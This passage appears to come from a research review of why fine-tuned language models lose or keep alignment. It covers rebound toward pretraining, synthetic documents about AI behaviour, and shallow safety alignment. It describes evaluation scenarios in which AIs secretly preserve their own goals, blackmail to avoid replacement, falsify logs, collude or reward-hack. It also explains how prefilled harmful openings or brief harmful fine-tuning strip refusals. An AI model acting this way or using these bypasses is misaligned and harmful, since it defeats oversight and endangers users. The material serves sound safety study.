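To test resistance, Ji and colleagues asked whether a model moves back toward its starting point more easily than it moves away. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B for one epoch on one of three datasets: Alpaca, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), or safe answers from BeaverTails, a collection of safe and unsafe answers to risky questions. They saved a checkpoint after each third of the data and had each one answer prompts it had not trained on.

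They then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones (forward alignment) and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones (inverse alignment). Between the first two checkpoints of Llama2-7B on Alpaca, the training loss was 0.1589 for inverse alignment and 0.2018 for forward alignment. Inverse alignment had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons of this kind.

The direction is consistent, but many of the differences are small. Half of the gaps are 0.016 or less, and one pair of TruthfulQA checkpoints had losses of 0.1719 and 0.1721. Ji and colleagues found a clearer gap when they applied a measure based on KL divergence to a finer series of Llama2-7B checkpoints. For the first pair, the measure was 0.2796 backward and 0.4568 forward.

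A lower loss may only mean that the answers of earlier checkpoints are easier to predict. However well a model learns, its average loss on new answers cannot fall below a minimum set by how unpredictable those answers are. If an early fine-tuning checkpoint writes short or repetitive answers, almost any model will have a low loss on them. Training an unrelated model on both sets of answers would separate this effect from resistance.

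Ordinary learning could also explain some of the result. A later checkpoint trained on an earlier one's answers has already seen all the data that shaped them, while an earlier checkpoint trained on a later one's answers has seen only part of it. Ji and colleagues argue against this kind of explanation. If familiarity explained the result, they reason, the second checkpoint should learn the third one's answers more easily than the first checkpoint does, and they say the Alpaca results do not show this.

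Their own figures mostly do. For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, the loss on the third checkpoint's answers was 0.2143 starting from the second checkpoint and 0.2346 starting from the first. Starting from the second checkpoint gave the lower loss in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and both exceptions were on Alpaca. All the checkpoints in this experiment came from fine-tuning, so none of the comparisons involves a return to the pretrained model.

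### The rebound experiment

The rebound experiment is closer to how later fine-tuning happens in practice. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. In one task, the positive examples were favorable film reviews and the negative ones were unfavorable reviews. They gave the model the first 2 to 8 tokens of a review, and a classifier judged the sentiment of what it wrote next. In the other task, the examples were safe and unsafe answers from BeaverTails, and a separate model scored the safety of the trained model's answers.

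Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but a small amount of negative data made their scores drop faster and end up lower. The decline eventually leveled off. Ji and colleagues interpret the fast drop as rebound, because the model is still far from its pretraining distribution, and the leveling off as resistance, because the model is now close to that distribution. The same pattern appeared on the film reviews when they replaced SFT in the second stage with any of four other methods, including DPO.

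A sentiment or safety score cannot distinguish a model that has returned to its pretraining distribution from one that has only learned the negative examples. Ji and colleagues therefore also measured the KL divergence from the pretrained model and counted how many unsafe examples it took to bring that divergence below 0.01.

| Safe examples in the first stage | Unsafe examples needed, Llama2-7B | Unsafe examples needed, Gemma-2B |
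|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 961 | 923 |
| 2,000 | 844 | 853 |
| 5,000 | 801 | 709 |
| 10,000 | 729 | 598 |

Llama2-7B moved further from the pretrained model with 10,000 safe examples than with 1,000 (a divergence of 0.27 against 0.21), yet it needed about a quarter fewer unsafe examples to return. This is the paper's best evidence for rebound. But after 1,000 safe examples, the model needed nearly as many unsafe ones to return. That hardly meets the definition of elasticity, which requires the return to take much less data than the alignment training.

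It is harder to say that pretraining caused the return. Training on unsafe answers weakens the effects of alignment training, but it also directly makes unsafe answers more likely, so a model could pass close to its pretrained state while moving toward the behavior in the new data. The leveling off is equally ambiguous, since a model also stops changing once it has learned its new examples.

The loss function explains part of the fast drop. Training on an answer produces a larger gradient when the model gives that answer a probability of 1% than when it gives it 50%. A thoroughly aligned model gives unsafe answers very low probabilities, so each unsafe example changes it more. This would explain why its score falls faster at first, but not why it ends up below the score of a model with less alignment training, because the difference in gradients should disappear once the two scores are equal.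 The models must therefore differ in something other than their current score.

Ji and colleagues also reversed the experiment, training first on unfavorable reviews and then on favorable ones, and the scores rebounded in that direction too. This is evidence against the idea that pretrained models always drift toward bad behavior. However, the second stage still directly teaches the opposite sentiment, which could itself explain the rebound. A better control would be a second stage unrelated to the behavior being tested.

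### Larger models and longer pretraining

Elasticity theory predicts that rebound should grow with the amount of pretraining. Ji and colleagues tested this on TinyLlama, a small open model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout pretraining. The checkpoint trained on 3.0 trillion tokens had scores that fell faster at the start of the negative training, and more slowly afterwards, than those of the 2.0 and 2.5 trillion checkpoints. Checkpoints from 0.1 to 1.0 trillion tokens showed the same trend, except that at 0.1 trillion the negative data hardly changed the model's sentiment. Ji and colleagues conclude that the effect begins between 0.1 and 0.5 trillion tokens.

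That threshold is hard to reconcile with the theorem. Even if each of 10,000 positive examples had 1,000 tokens, 0.1 trillion tokens of pretraining would give a $k$ of 10,000, the same as in the 10-trillion-token example. The theorem would predict a strong effect at that ratio, but the experiment found almost none.

Longer pretraining might also make a model more fragile without pulling it in any particular direction. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but afterwards it scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following.

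To find out why, Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the parameters. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more the same amount of noise raised its loss on ordinary web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also raised this loss more in models that had been pretrained for longer. Random noise contains no data and has no preferred direction, so a pull toward the pretraining distribution cannot explain the larger increase in loss in the noise experiment.

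This suggests another reading of the TinyLlama result: a longer-pretrained model's behavior may change faster because every update disturbs it more. It also conflicts with the spring analogy. If more pretraining data stiffened the spring, the model's fit to web text should have become harder to disturb, but it became easier. Still, Springer and colleagues found no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so fragility may not explain rebound in larger models.

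Another difficulty with the public checkpoints is that developers lower the learning rate during pretraining, so checkpoints from one run differ in their latest learning rate as well as in their amount of data. Springer and colleagues point this out for OLMo, and it probably applies to TinyLlama too. Springer and colleagues avoided the problem in their small models by lowering the learning rate to zero in every run.

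To test the effect of model size, Ji and colleagues compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger models lost their positive behavior faster at first and more slowly later, and a 72-billion-parameter model also showed elasticity. But larger models tend to learn more from each example, so the faster initial drop could come from learning the negative data faster rather than from a stronger pull toward pretraining. The experiment had no second stage of training on unrelated data, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

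### An account with two forces

Huang and colleagues explain rebound without referring to dataset size. They define an alignment score $S$ as the probability that the model's answer to a prompt belongs to a chosen set of aligned answers. In practice, a second model classifies answers as aligned or not. They then calculate how one small step of SFT changes $S$ and split the change into a "driving force" and a "rebound force".

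The driving force depends on the training data. It raises $S$ if the data resemble the model's own aligned answers more than its misaligned ones, and lowers $S$ in the opposite case. The rebound force depends on the probabilities the model currently gives to its answers, and it works against whichever kind of answer is more probable.

The formula is simplest when an answer is a single token and an update to one token's score leaves the scores of the others unchanged. Huang and colleagues call this the identity-kernel case. With a learning rate of $\eta$,

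$$\Delta S \approx \eta\, S(1-S)\left[\sum_i (a_i - b_i)\,p_i \;-\; S\sum_i a_i^2 \;+\; (1-S)\sum_i b_i^2\right]$$

Here $a_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ when the model gives an aligned answer, $b_i$ is its probability when the model gives a misaligned one, and $p_i$ is answer $i$'s share of the training data. The sum containing $p_i$ is the driving force, and the rest of the bracket is the rebound force. The sum $\sum_i a_i^2$ is the chance that two aligned answers drawn at random are identical, so it measures how narrow the model's aligned behavior is.

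Suppose a model gives aligned answers 90% of the time and spreads its misaligned answers evenly over 100 possibilities, so that $\sum_i b_i^2$ is 0.01. Suppose also that the new data favor neither kind of answer and the driving force is zero. If the model's aligned answer is always the same refusal, $\sum_i a_i^2$ is 1 and the bracket is -0.899. If it uses ten different refusals equally often, the sum is 0.1 and the bracket is -0.089. The model with one refusal loses alignment about ten times as fast.

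The force can also make a misaligned model more aligned. If a model gives aligned answers only 10% of the time, and has ten equally common aligned answers and ten equally common misaligned ones, the bracket is +0.08 and the alignment score rises. Misaligned states should therefore be as unstable as aligned ones.

This formula has no term for pretraining. With neutral data, $S$ stops changing when $S\sum_i a_i^2 = (1-S)\sum_i b_i^2$. If both kinds of answer are equally varied, this happens at 50%, whatever the pretrained model's score was. The simplified formula therefore predicts that a model moves away from extremes, not that it returns to its pretrained level.

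For whole answers, Huang and colleagues weight each term by how much an update on one prompt changes the model's predictions on another. They assume that these influences stay fairly stable during fine-tuning, but do not assume this for pretraining. If updates on the new prompts had no influence on safety prompts, neither force would affect safety. No one can measure the forces directly in a large model, so their experiments test only whether behavior follows the predicted pattern.

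### Rebound in both directions

To avoid traces of earlier alignment training, Huang and colleagues started from base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. They first trained each model on Alpaca so that it could follow instructions. Each later stage used 8,192 examples, and the results are averages over three random seeds.

One experiment trained models on safe answers and then on unsafe ones. It left out Qwen3-8B because the base version already showed some safety training. Another experiment used data that produce emergent misalignment, with bad advice first and good advice afterwards. In both, scores quickly returned to their level before the first stage, however long that stage had run. A few steps on good advice removed most of the misaligned behavior. Training on film reviews gave the same result, whichever kind of review came first.

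The quick return of misaligned models fits the repair of emergent misalignment that Wang and colleagues reported, and it extends rebound to unwanted behavior. But as in Ji and colleagues' experiments, the second stage taught the opposite of the first, which weakens the evidence. The same models also relearned faster, which indicates that their return was incomplete.

### Narrow alignment data

This theory differs from elasticity in its prediction about narrowness. Huang and colleagues tested that prediction with four sets of safe answers to harmful instructions compiled by Qi and colleagues. In the narrowest set, every answer was the same one-sentence refusal. The second set used ten fixed refusals. The third contained ordinary safe answers written by Qwen3-8B, and the most varied set contained those answers rewritten in ten styles, such as poetic or technical.

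Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on one of these sets, then continued training on either unsafe answers or Alpaca. In the first stage, more varied answers produced higher safety scores. In the second, models trained on less varied answers lost safety faster, whether the new data was unsafe answers or Alpaca, even when compared at equal safety scores.

Matching the scores is important because two models with the same safety score can lose safety at different rates. A hidden difference of this kind is needed to explain the results of Ji and colleagues. More alignment training may make a model's safe answers less varied as well as more frequent, which could be why the most thoroughly aligned models ended up lowest. If so, developers should vary the example answers, so that the bicycle model learns to admit a product's faults in many ways instead of reciting one disclaimer.

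The four sets differed in length as well as variety. A single sentence of refusal is much shorter than an ordinary safe answer, so models with the narrowest data trained on fewer tokens and fewer reasons for refusing. Sets of equal length but different variety would separate these effects.

The use of Alpaca as unrelated data is a more serious problem. Huang and colleagues expected it to produce little driving force, so that the rebound force would act almost alone. But Alpaca may itself teach a model to comply, as Qi and colleagues suspected. The models had also trained on Alpaca during the warm-up, so the second stage returned them to the data that had set their baseline. Under the theory's account of relearning, renewed training on familiar data should work especially fast.

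The loss of safety after fine-tuning on Alpaca could therefore come from a pull back toward an earlier state, from being trained again to comply with requests, or from both. Fine-tuning on text that contains no requests, such as encyclopedia articles, would test this more cleanly. To separate the theory from elasticity, an experimenter would also have to vary the amount of pretraining and the narrowness of the alignment data independently. Ji and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining, and Huang and colleagues varied the narrowness of the alignment data.

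## The view that dispositions from pretraining last

Ji and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining text but not its content. The content could matter too, because a model learns from it how different kinds of speakers behave, including AI assistants. That knowledge forms the model's alignment prior, since it has little else to rely on when a developer first asks it to answer as an assistant.

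On this view, post-training shifts the alignment prior without replacing it, so two models pretrained on different text about AI should still differ after identical post-training. This is a weaker claim than elasticity, because it doesn't require a model to move back toward its earlier behavior when someone trains it further. If the bicycle model had been pretrained mostly on text about deceptive machines, it would start its honesty training with a stronger tendency to deceive and keep some of it afterward. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment, because stories about misaligned AI would help produce it.

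### Four models with different text about AI

Tice and colleagues pretrained four models on data that differed in its text about AI. The first model was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they used keywords to find text about AI or hostile machines, 9.3% of the pretraining data, and replaced it with repeats of other documents. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other. These documents made up about 1% of the data in both pretraining and midtraining.

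Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 4,174 test questions, drawing on articles, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. The misaligned action always has some practical appeal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown.

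For each of the 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chose well, and about as many in which it chose badly. The documents, which included news stories, research papers and film plots, explained why the AI had rejected the other option. The textbook questions had no matching documents.

The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices, averaged over eight versions of each prompt. The last two columns show results for the models after SFT and DPO, with a system prompt that calls the model either "an AI assistant" or "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

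| Text about AI | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, "AI assistant" | Post-trained, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 39.6 | 41.0 | 33.5 |
| Mostly removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 31.4 | 27.7 |
| Misaligned documents added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 | 20.9 |
| Aligned documents added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 12.4 | 9.3 |

Among the base models, the aligned documents had by far the largest effect, and this effect carried over to the textbook questions. Removing text about AI helped less. The misaligned documents added 6 points on the article questions and almost nothing on the textbook questions.

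The higher rates are hard to interpret because a model that guessed at random would score 50%. The model trained on ordinary text also had the strongest tendency to favor an option for its position in the list, which moves a score toward 50% because each question appeared with its options in both orders. A rate of 45% may therefore reflect confusion as much as a disposition to misbehave, though confusion can't explain a rate of 9%.

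### What remained after post-training

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. With the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 33.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the one trained with aligned documents. Post-training had narrowed the gap between them from about 36 percentage points to about 24. That most of the gap remained is good evidence that post-training does not simply overwrite what came before.

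However, the post-training did little to change this behavior. Its safety examples dealt mainly with dangerous or toxic requests, while the test questions were about deception and the pursuit of power. The base models' prompts introduced the model as an AI, so the "AI assistant" column gives the closest comparison. In that column, the model trained on ordinary text fell only from 44.7% to 41.0%, and the model trained on filtered text hardly changed. The model trained with aligned documents got slightly worse, which Tice and colleagues attribute to the difference in subject between the safety examples and the test questions.

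The experiment therefore shows that a disposition can last through post-training that is mostly about other things. Examples aimed at the same choices might have removed it, as a few contrary examples overrode midtraining in the experiment by Baines and colleagues.

Developers can also reach similar rates without special documents. On the same questions and with the same "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, OLMo 2 7B chose the misaligned action 7.7% of the time and Olmo 3 7B did so 13.3% of the time. Tice and colleagues copied their SFT and DPO from Olmo 3, but Olmo 3 also had RL and about 12 times as much pretraining. Either could explain why it chose the misaligned action less often than their own model trained on ordinary text, which did so 33.5% of the time.

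The lasting effect was also narrow. Before post-training, the model pretrained with aligned documents scored lower on questionnaires for psychopathy and Machiavellianism than the one pretrained with ordinary text, but post-training removed most of that difference. The base models differed little on broader traits such as extraversion and agreeableness.

### Results that do not fit

The model with extra misaligned documents began as the worst of the four but ended at 20.9%, well below the 33.5% of the model with ordinary text. This suggests that stories of misaligned AI don't simply make models misaligned. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen a lot of bad behavior may represent it more distinctly, making it easier for post-training to suppress. They point to earlier work in which toxic pretraining text had this effect.

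That explanation is probably incomplete, because the improvement started before post-training. The same model's rate fell sharply over the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although misaligned documents were as common there as in pretraining. The researchers found no clear reason for this. They trained each model only once, so their error bars show variation between prompt wordings but not between training runs. Chance differences between runs could explain some of the smaller or stranger results, though probably not the gap between 9% and 34%.

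Good documents also did not prevent the emergent misalignment that all four models showed after narrow fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues used three sets of bad advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports, and no kind of pretraining consistently reduced the effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on synthetic documents beforehand also did not prevent misalignment that grows out of reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in how its work is scored.

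These failures show that a good alignment prior has limits. It affects how a model behaves on subjects that later training doesn't cover, but there is no sign that it makes the model resist later training on bad examples.

### When the documents appear

Tice and colleagues also trained models that saw the synthetic documents only late. Some saw them during midtraining, the last 9% of training before post-training. Others had ordinary midtraining and then an extra stage of 1 billion tokens, which made up the last 1%. Half of those tokens came from the documents and half were repeated from midtraining. The table shows how often each model made the misaligned choice on the article questions after post-training, without a system prompt. The model trained on ordinary text did so 34.9% of the time.

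| When the documents appeared | Tokens of documents | Aligned documents, before and after post-training | Misaligned documents, before and after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2%, then 13.2% | 50.8%, then 26.9% |
| Midtraining only | 500 million | 6.0%, then 24.2% | 67.2%, then 44.6% |
| Last 1% only | 500 million | 0.9%, then 15.2% | 73.5%, then 45.7% |

Before post-training, later documents had larger effects in both directions. After post-training, the rate was 15.2% with aligned documents in the last 1%, close to the 13.2% with aligned documents throughout, even though the first version used less than a tenth as many tokens. With the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, the rate was about 9% for both versions.

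A lasting disposition may therefore come from almost anything the model learned before it became an assistant, not only from the bulk of pretraining. This is useful to developers because training an existing base model on more documents costs far less than pretraining a new one.

Late misaligned documents also had the effect the simple theory predicts. Both models trained on them stayed about 10 points worse than the model trained on ordinary text, whereas a model trained on misaligned documents throughout ended up 8 points better. The result for aligned documents added only in midtraining is harder to explain. That model used the same 500 million tokens as the model given them in the final 1% of training, yet its rate after post-training was 9 points higher. If later documents simply had more effect, its rate should have been between those of the other two base models before post-training,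 as it was, and stayed near theirs afterwards. With one run for each condition, the order of the three rates after post-training is uncertain.

### Further training on harmless data

Elasticity predicts that more training would return the rates to their levels before post-training. To test this, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. The rates generally stayed at their post-training levels.

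An earlier draft of the study reported the opposite. After a shorter run on a slightly different mix, the models trained on ordinary text and those trained on misaligned documents returned to their old rates. The longer run did not reproduce this result, and the researchers withdrew the claim.

The longer run is decent evidence against elasticity, mostly because of the model with misaligned documents. Its rate had dropped from 50.8% to about 27% during post-training, so a return would have been obvious, and it did not happen. The other models' rates had moved too little during post-training for a return to be obvious. However, part of the later training repeated multiple-choice questions from midtraining and SFT, which may have helped preserve the models' behavior on multiple-choice tests.

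### OpenAI's experiment with a larger model

All of these results come from small models that pick one of two options. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak, Raymond and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of documents with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, one copy trained on 230,000 aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), a second trained on the same number of misaligned documents, and a third skipped this stage.

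All three models then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not hide or strengthen the effect of the documents. The finished models had about the same general ability.

On the two-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the model trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. Compared with the original study, all three models chose well much more often and differed less from one another. They differed even less on the textbook questions.

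Seven chat-format tests showed no such order. They included real ChatGPT conversations selected because they tend to draw out deception, and a scenario in which the model can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly on five of the seven tests. The model trained on aligned documents did better on the blackmail test, and the other did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being.

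Results were as mixed on the agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task over several steps. Some tests measured whether the model secretly broke rules. Others gave it programming problems with no honest solution, so any success meant cheating. The model trained on aligned documents did best on the tests for falsifying logs and colluding with other agents, but worst on the test of checking long documents. Averaged over all these tests, the three models did not differ significantly.

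| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
| Synthetic documents | 500 million to 5.5 billion tokens | 340 million tokens |
| Ordinary text mixed in | Yes | No |
| Later training | SFT and DPO, with safety examples | SFT and RL, without safety examples |
| How the model answers | Directly | After reasoning |
| Tests | Two-choice questions, personality questionnaires | Two-choice questions, chat, agentic tasks |

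### Why the two studies disagree

Differences in the tests probably explain much of the disagreement. The two studies found an effect in the same direction on the one test they share, and Tice and colleagues did not run the tests on which OpenAI found no effect. The synthetic documents describe an AI in almost the same situations as the test questions, so a model could learn from them which option an AI takes in that kind of dilemma without becoming more honest in a conversation about something else.

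Other results in the original study support this reading. In one variant, Tice and colleagues replaced the documents matched to the test questions with about 880 million tokens of public-domain fiction rewritten to include kind AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These stories improved the models' choices much less than the matched documents did. The researchers say the main reason may be that the matched documents were more similar to the test. The personality differences also disappeared after post-training, which fits the same reading.

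The kind of later training may also matter. In the OpenAI experiment, scores on every chat test except blackmail improved as RL went on, even though none of the rewards were for alignment. On the chat and agentic tests, additional RL changed the scores more than the documents did. Tice and colleagues did not include a comparable RL stage. Putting their models through the same RL, or giving the chat tests to the larger model before RL, would help separate the effect of training from the effect of the test.

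The amount and timing of the documents are less convincing explanations on their own. OpenAI used 340 million tokens, not far below the 500 million that worked nearly as well as 5.5 billion in the smaller models. But a larger model was probably trained on much more ordinary text about AI, so the same documents may shift its predictions about AI less. OpenAI also suggests that using more documents, or introducing them earlier, might have worked better.

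Reasoning before answering could reduce the effect too, since the model can infer what its developers would want instead of relying on its first inclination. It can also infer that someone is testing it. OpenAI warns that documents about AI misbehavior might make models better at recognizing tests without improving their behavior, and neither study ruled this out.

On all seven chat tests, both kinds of documents left the larger model at least as well aligned as no documents did, which complicates the idea of an alignment prior. OpenAI suggests that training on either kind of document makes alignment more prominent to the model, and that RL then teaches good behavior more efficiently. The smaller model trained on misaligned documents throughout pretraining also improved. But the smaller models that were trained on misaligned documents late, as the larger model was, stayed worse than the baseline.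 Prominence can't explain the results for both the larger model and these smaller ones unless it helps RL in a way that it doesn't help SFT and DPO.

### Concern for animals

Researchers can test persistence more cleanly with a value that ordinary post-training rarely touches. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on a few thousand synthetic documents that associate good outcomes with concern for animals. They asked the model 26 questions about situations such as moving a colony of urban foxes, and used a second language model to grade whether each answer took the animals' welfare into account.

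Their best comparison used a control model trained on documents about urban density. They fine-tuned both models on 5,000 unrelated questions and answers. Afterwards, the model trained on the animal documents scored 55.7% and the control scored 44.8%. Both models had the same amount and format of training, so the 11-point lead probably came from the content of the documents.

Another comparison gave this view less support. One model was trained on documents about animals, and another on questions with compassionate answers. The model trained on documents initially scored 76.8%, against 40.4% for the other. After further training on 2,500 unrelated examples, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%, and after 5,000 they were 52.2% and 51.7%. The documents had also supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the early lead is weak evidence about the effect of format alone.

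The second model's score rose by 11 points during training that had nothing to do with animals, so the test partly measures how well a model answers questions in general. The gap closed both because the first model became less compassionate and because the second became better at answering questions. The first model's steep drop from 76.8% is still hard to explain without some real loss of compassion.

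Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that this conflicts with the persistence that Tice and colleagues found. They suggest that the order of training explains the difference, because they added documents to a model that was already an assistant, while Tice and colleagues added them beforehand. This is true of both comparisons above, but not of the experiment for which they offer the explanation. That experiment started from the base version of Llama, and SFT greatly reduced compassion there too. The amount of data may matter more. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about 5 million tokens of documents in the comparison of formats, roughly a hundredth of the smallest amount in the other study.

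The same experiment with the base version gives some support to the idea that a model learns what an AI assistant is like. One set of documents described concern for animals without mentioning AI, and another described AI assistants as naturally developing it. The second set made the model noticeably more compassionate. The model also scored higher on a short test of compassion toward people after training on the animal documents than after training on the urban-density documents, and the difference remained after unrelated fine-tuning. This generalization is wider than what OpenAI found, but the evidence comes from one small model and a few dozen questions.

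### Confidence before and after SFT

Pretraining may also leave lasting traits unrelated to values, such as the confidence of a model's answers. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference works. They then applied SFT to every model using the same dataset and tested them on 20 benchmarks in four categories.

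A model's confidence on a benchmark is the average probability it gives to the answers it chooses. Within each category, Fan and colleagues calculated the correlation between accuracy $\mathbf{a}$ and confidence $\mathbf{c}$ across benchmarks:

$$r_{align} = \text{corr}(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{c})$$

$r_{align}$ is a rough measure of calibration, and a high value means that the model is more confident on the benchmarks where it is more accurate. The name has nothing to do with alignment training. To see whether the pattern lasts, the paper compares the nine values of $r_{align}$ from before SFT with the nine from after it. A positive correlation means that the mixtures which gave better calibration before SFT also tended to do so afterwards.

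| Category | 240 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Science | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Meaning of words and sentences | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Natural language inference | -0.41 | -0.40 |

The pattern partly persisted in three categories but reversed in the fourth, natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Mixtures that produced good calibration on this task before SFT tended to produce poor calibration after it. How the same SFT changes the influence of pretraining can therefore depend on the task.

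The individual figures are weak evidence, however. With nine mixtures, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the 0.73 for commonsense reasoning does. The reversal is somewhat more believable because it appeared at both sizes, but each value of $r_{align}$ in that category comes from just four benchmarks.

The correlations that were positive also shrank in the larger models. On individual benchmarks, the average correlation between confidence before and after SFT was about 0.7 in the smaller models and 0.4 in the larger ones. For accuracy, the correlation was higher in the larger models, at about 0.6 compared with 0.5. Fan and colleagues conclude that larger models reorganize their confidence more during SFT, which would mean that this effect of pretraining weakens with size. But the larger models also received twice as many SFT steps,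 at half the learning rate, so longer training could have caused some of the change. The study did not test safety behavior, and patterns of confidence may not last in the same way as a tendency to deceive.

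## The view that alignment training changes only the start of an answer

Pretraining may still show in a finished model because alignment training barely changed most of the model's predictions. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that this happens when developers train models to refuse harmful requests. They call such alignment shallow because it changes little beyond the few tokens that begin a refusal. Unlike elasticity, this explanation doesn't require a force that pulls the model back toward pretraining, because the later predictions never moved far from it.

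If a customer asked the bicycle model how to break someone else's lock, alignment training might supply only the words "I'm sorry", and pretraining would supply the rest of the apology. If the answer began with "Of course" instead, it would continue just as smoothly into instructions, because people who write "Of course" usually go on to help.

### Comparing two models token by token

To locate the change, Qi and colleagues computed the KL divergence between an aligned model and its pretrained version separately at each position $k$ of an answer:

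$$D_k = D_{KL}\big(\pi_{aligned}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{base}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

The measure compares the two models' probabilities for the next token, given the same request $x$ and the same answer so far, $y_{<k}$. Suppose the aligned model begins a refusal 96% of the time and the base model 30% of the time. If there are only two options at each position, the divergence at the first position is about 1.0. If the aligned and base models later give some token probabilities of 90% and 88%, the divergence there is only 0.002.

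The requests were the 330 harmful instructions from the 2023 experiments with Alpaca and Dolly, which Qi also led. A third model, which had no working safety training, wrote harmful answers to them. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. An aligned model would rarely write these answers itself, so the result shows how little alignment training changed the models' response to harmful text that has already been written. Consistent with this, the aligned models almost never produced harmful content on their own, but did so more than half the time when given the beginning of a harmful answer.

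A separate experiment tested whether pretraining can supply the rest of a refusal. The aligned Llama-2 model began 96.1% of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues started the pretrained models' answers with similar words and let the models continue. The pretrained Llama-2-7B normally gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 16.4% of the time after "I cannot" and 2.1% after "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 8.7% and 1.0%. A few opening words therefore account for most of the difference in safety between the pretrained and aligned models, at least when a user makes a harmful request directly.

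### What later fine-tuning does to the opening

Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned the aligned Llama-2 model on a small set of harmful examples and recorded the loss and gradient size at each token position. Both were much larger for the first few tokens, because the aligned model gave a very low probability to a compliant opening but not to the words that follow it. Fine-tuning also changed the model's probabilities most at the start of an answer. After six updates, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%.

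If a refusal depends on a few early tokens, and fine-tuning changes those tokens fastest, a short run can remove the refusal without changing much else. Qi and colleagues suggest that the early tokens may also matter when the new data are harmless. The bicycle firm's sales conversations probably open with eager agreement, which would train the model away from refusing at the position where refusals begin.

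### Two remedies

One remedy is to train the model to refuse even after it has started a harmful answer. Each "recovery example" contains a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. People rarely write such text, so ordinary alignment data contain little of it. Qi and colleagues trained the aligned Llama-2 model further on 256 of these examples. Half the time they left out the harmful beginning, and otherwise it was up to 100 tokens long. To keep the model useful, they gave 80% of the weight in the loss to ordinary instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers.

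The divergence from the pretrained model rose at later positions. Since KL divergence does not measure whether a change is an improvement, Qi and colleagues also tested behavior. When an answer already contained 40 harmful tokens, the original model produced more harmful content 57.0% of the time and the retrained model 4.5%. The retrained model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, was 49.5%, down from the original's 51.8%.

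Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) show in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that the form of the safety examples matters, so not just any additional safety data would have had this effect. They trained the same Llama-2 model on Qi and colleagues' safety data, either with plain refusals or with refusals that follow a harmful beginning. After 25 harmful tokens, the version trained on plain refusals continued harmfully 75.3% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the other.

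The other remedy protects the opening during later fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues replaced the usual loss with

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{aligned}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta_t$ controls how strongly position $t$ stays near the aligned model. At the start of fine-tuning, every token has the same weight as in ordinary SFT. As a token becomes more likely than it was under the aligned model, its weight shrinks. Once it is ten times as likely, the weight is 2% of the ordinary one if $\beta_t$ is 2, but still 89% if $\beta_t$ is 0.1. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

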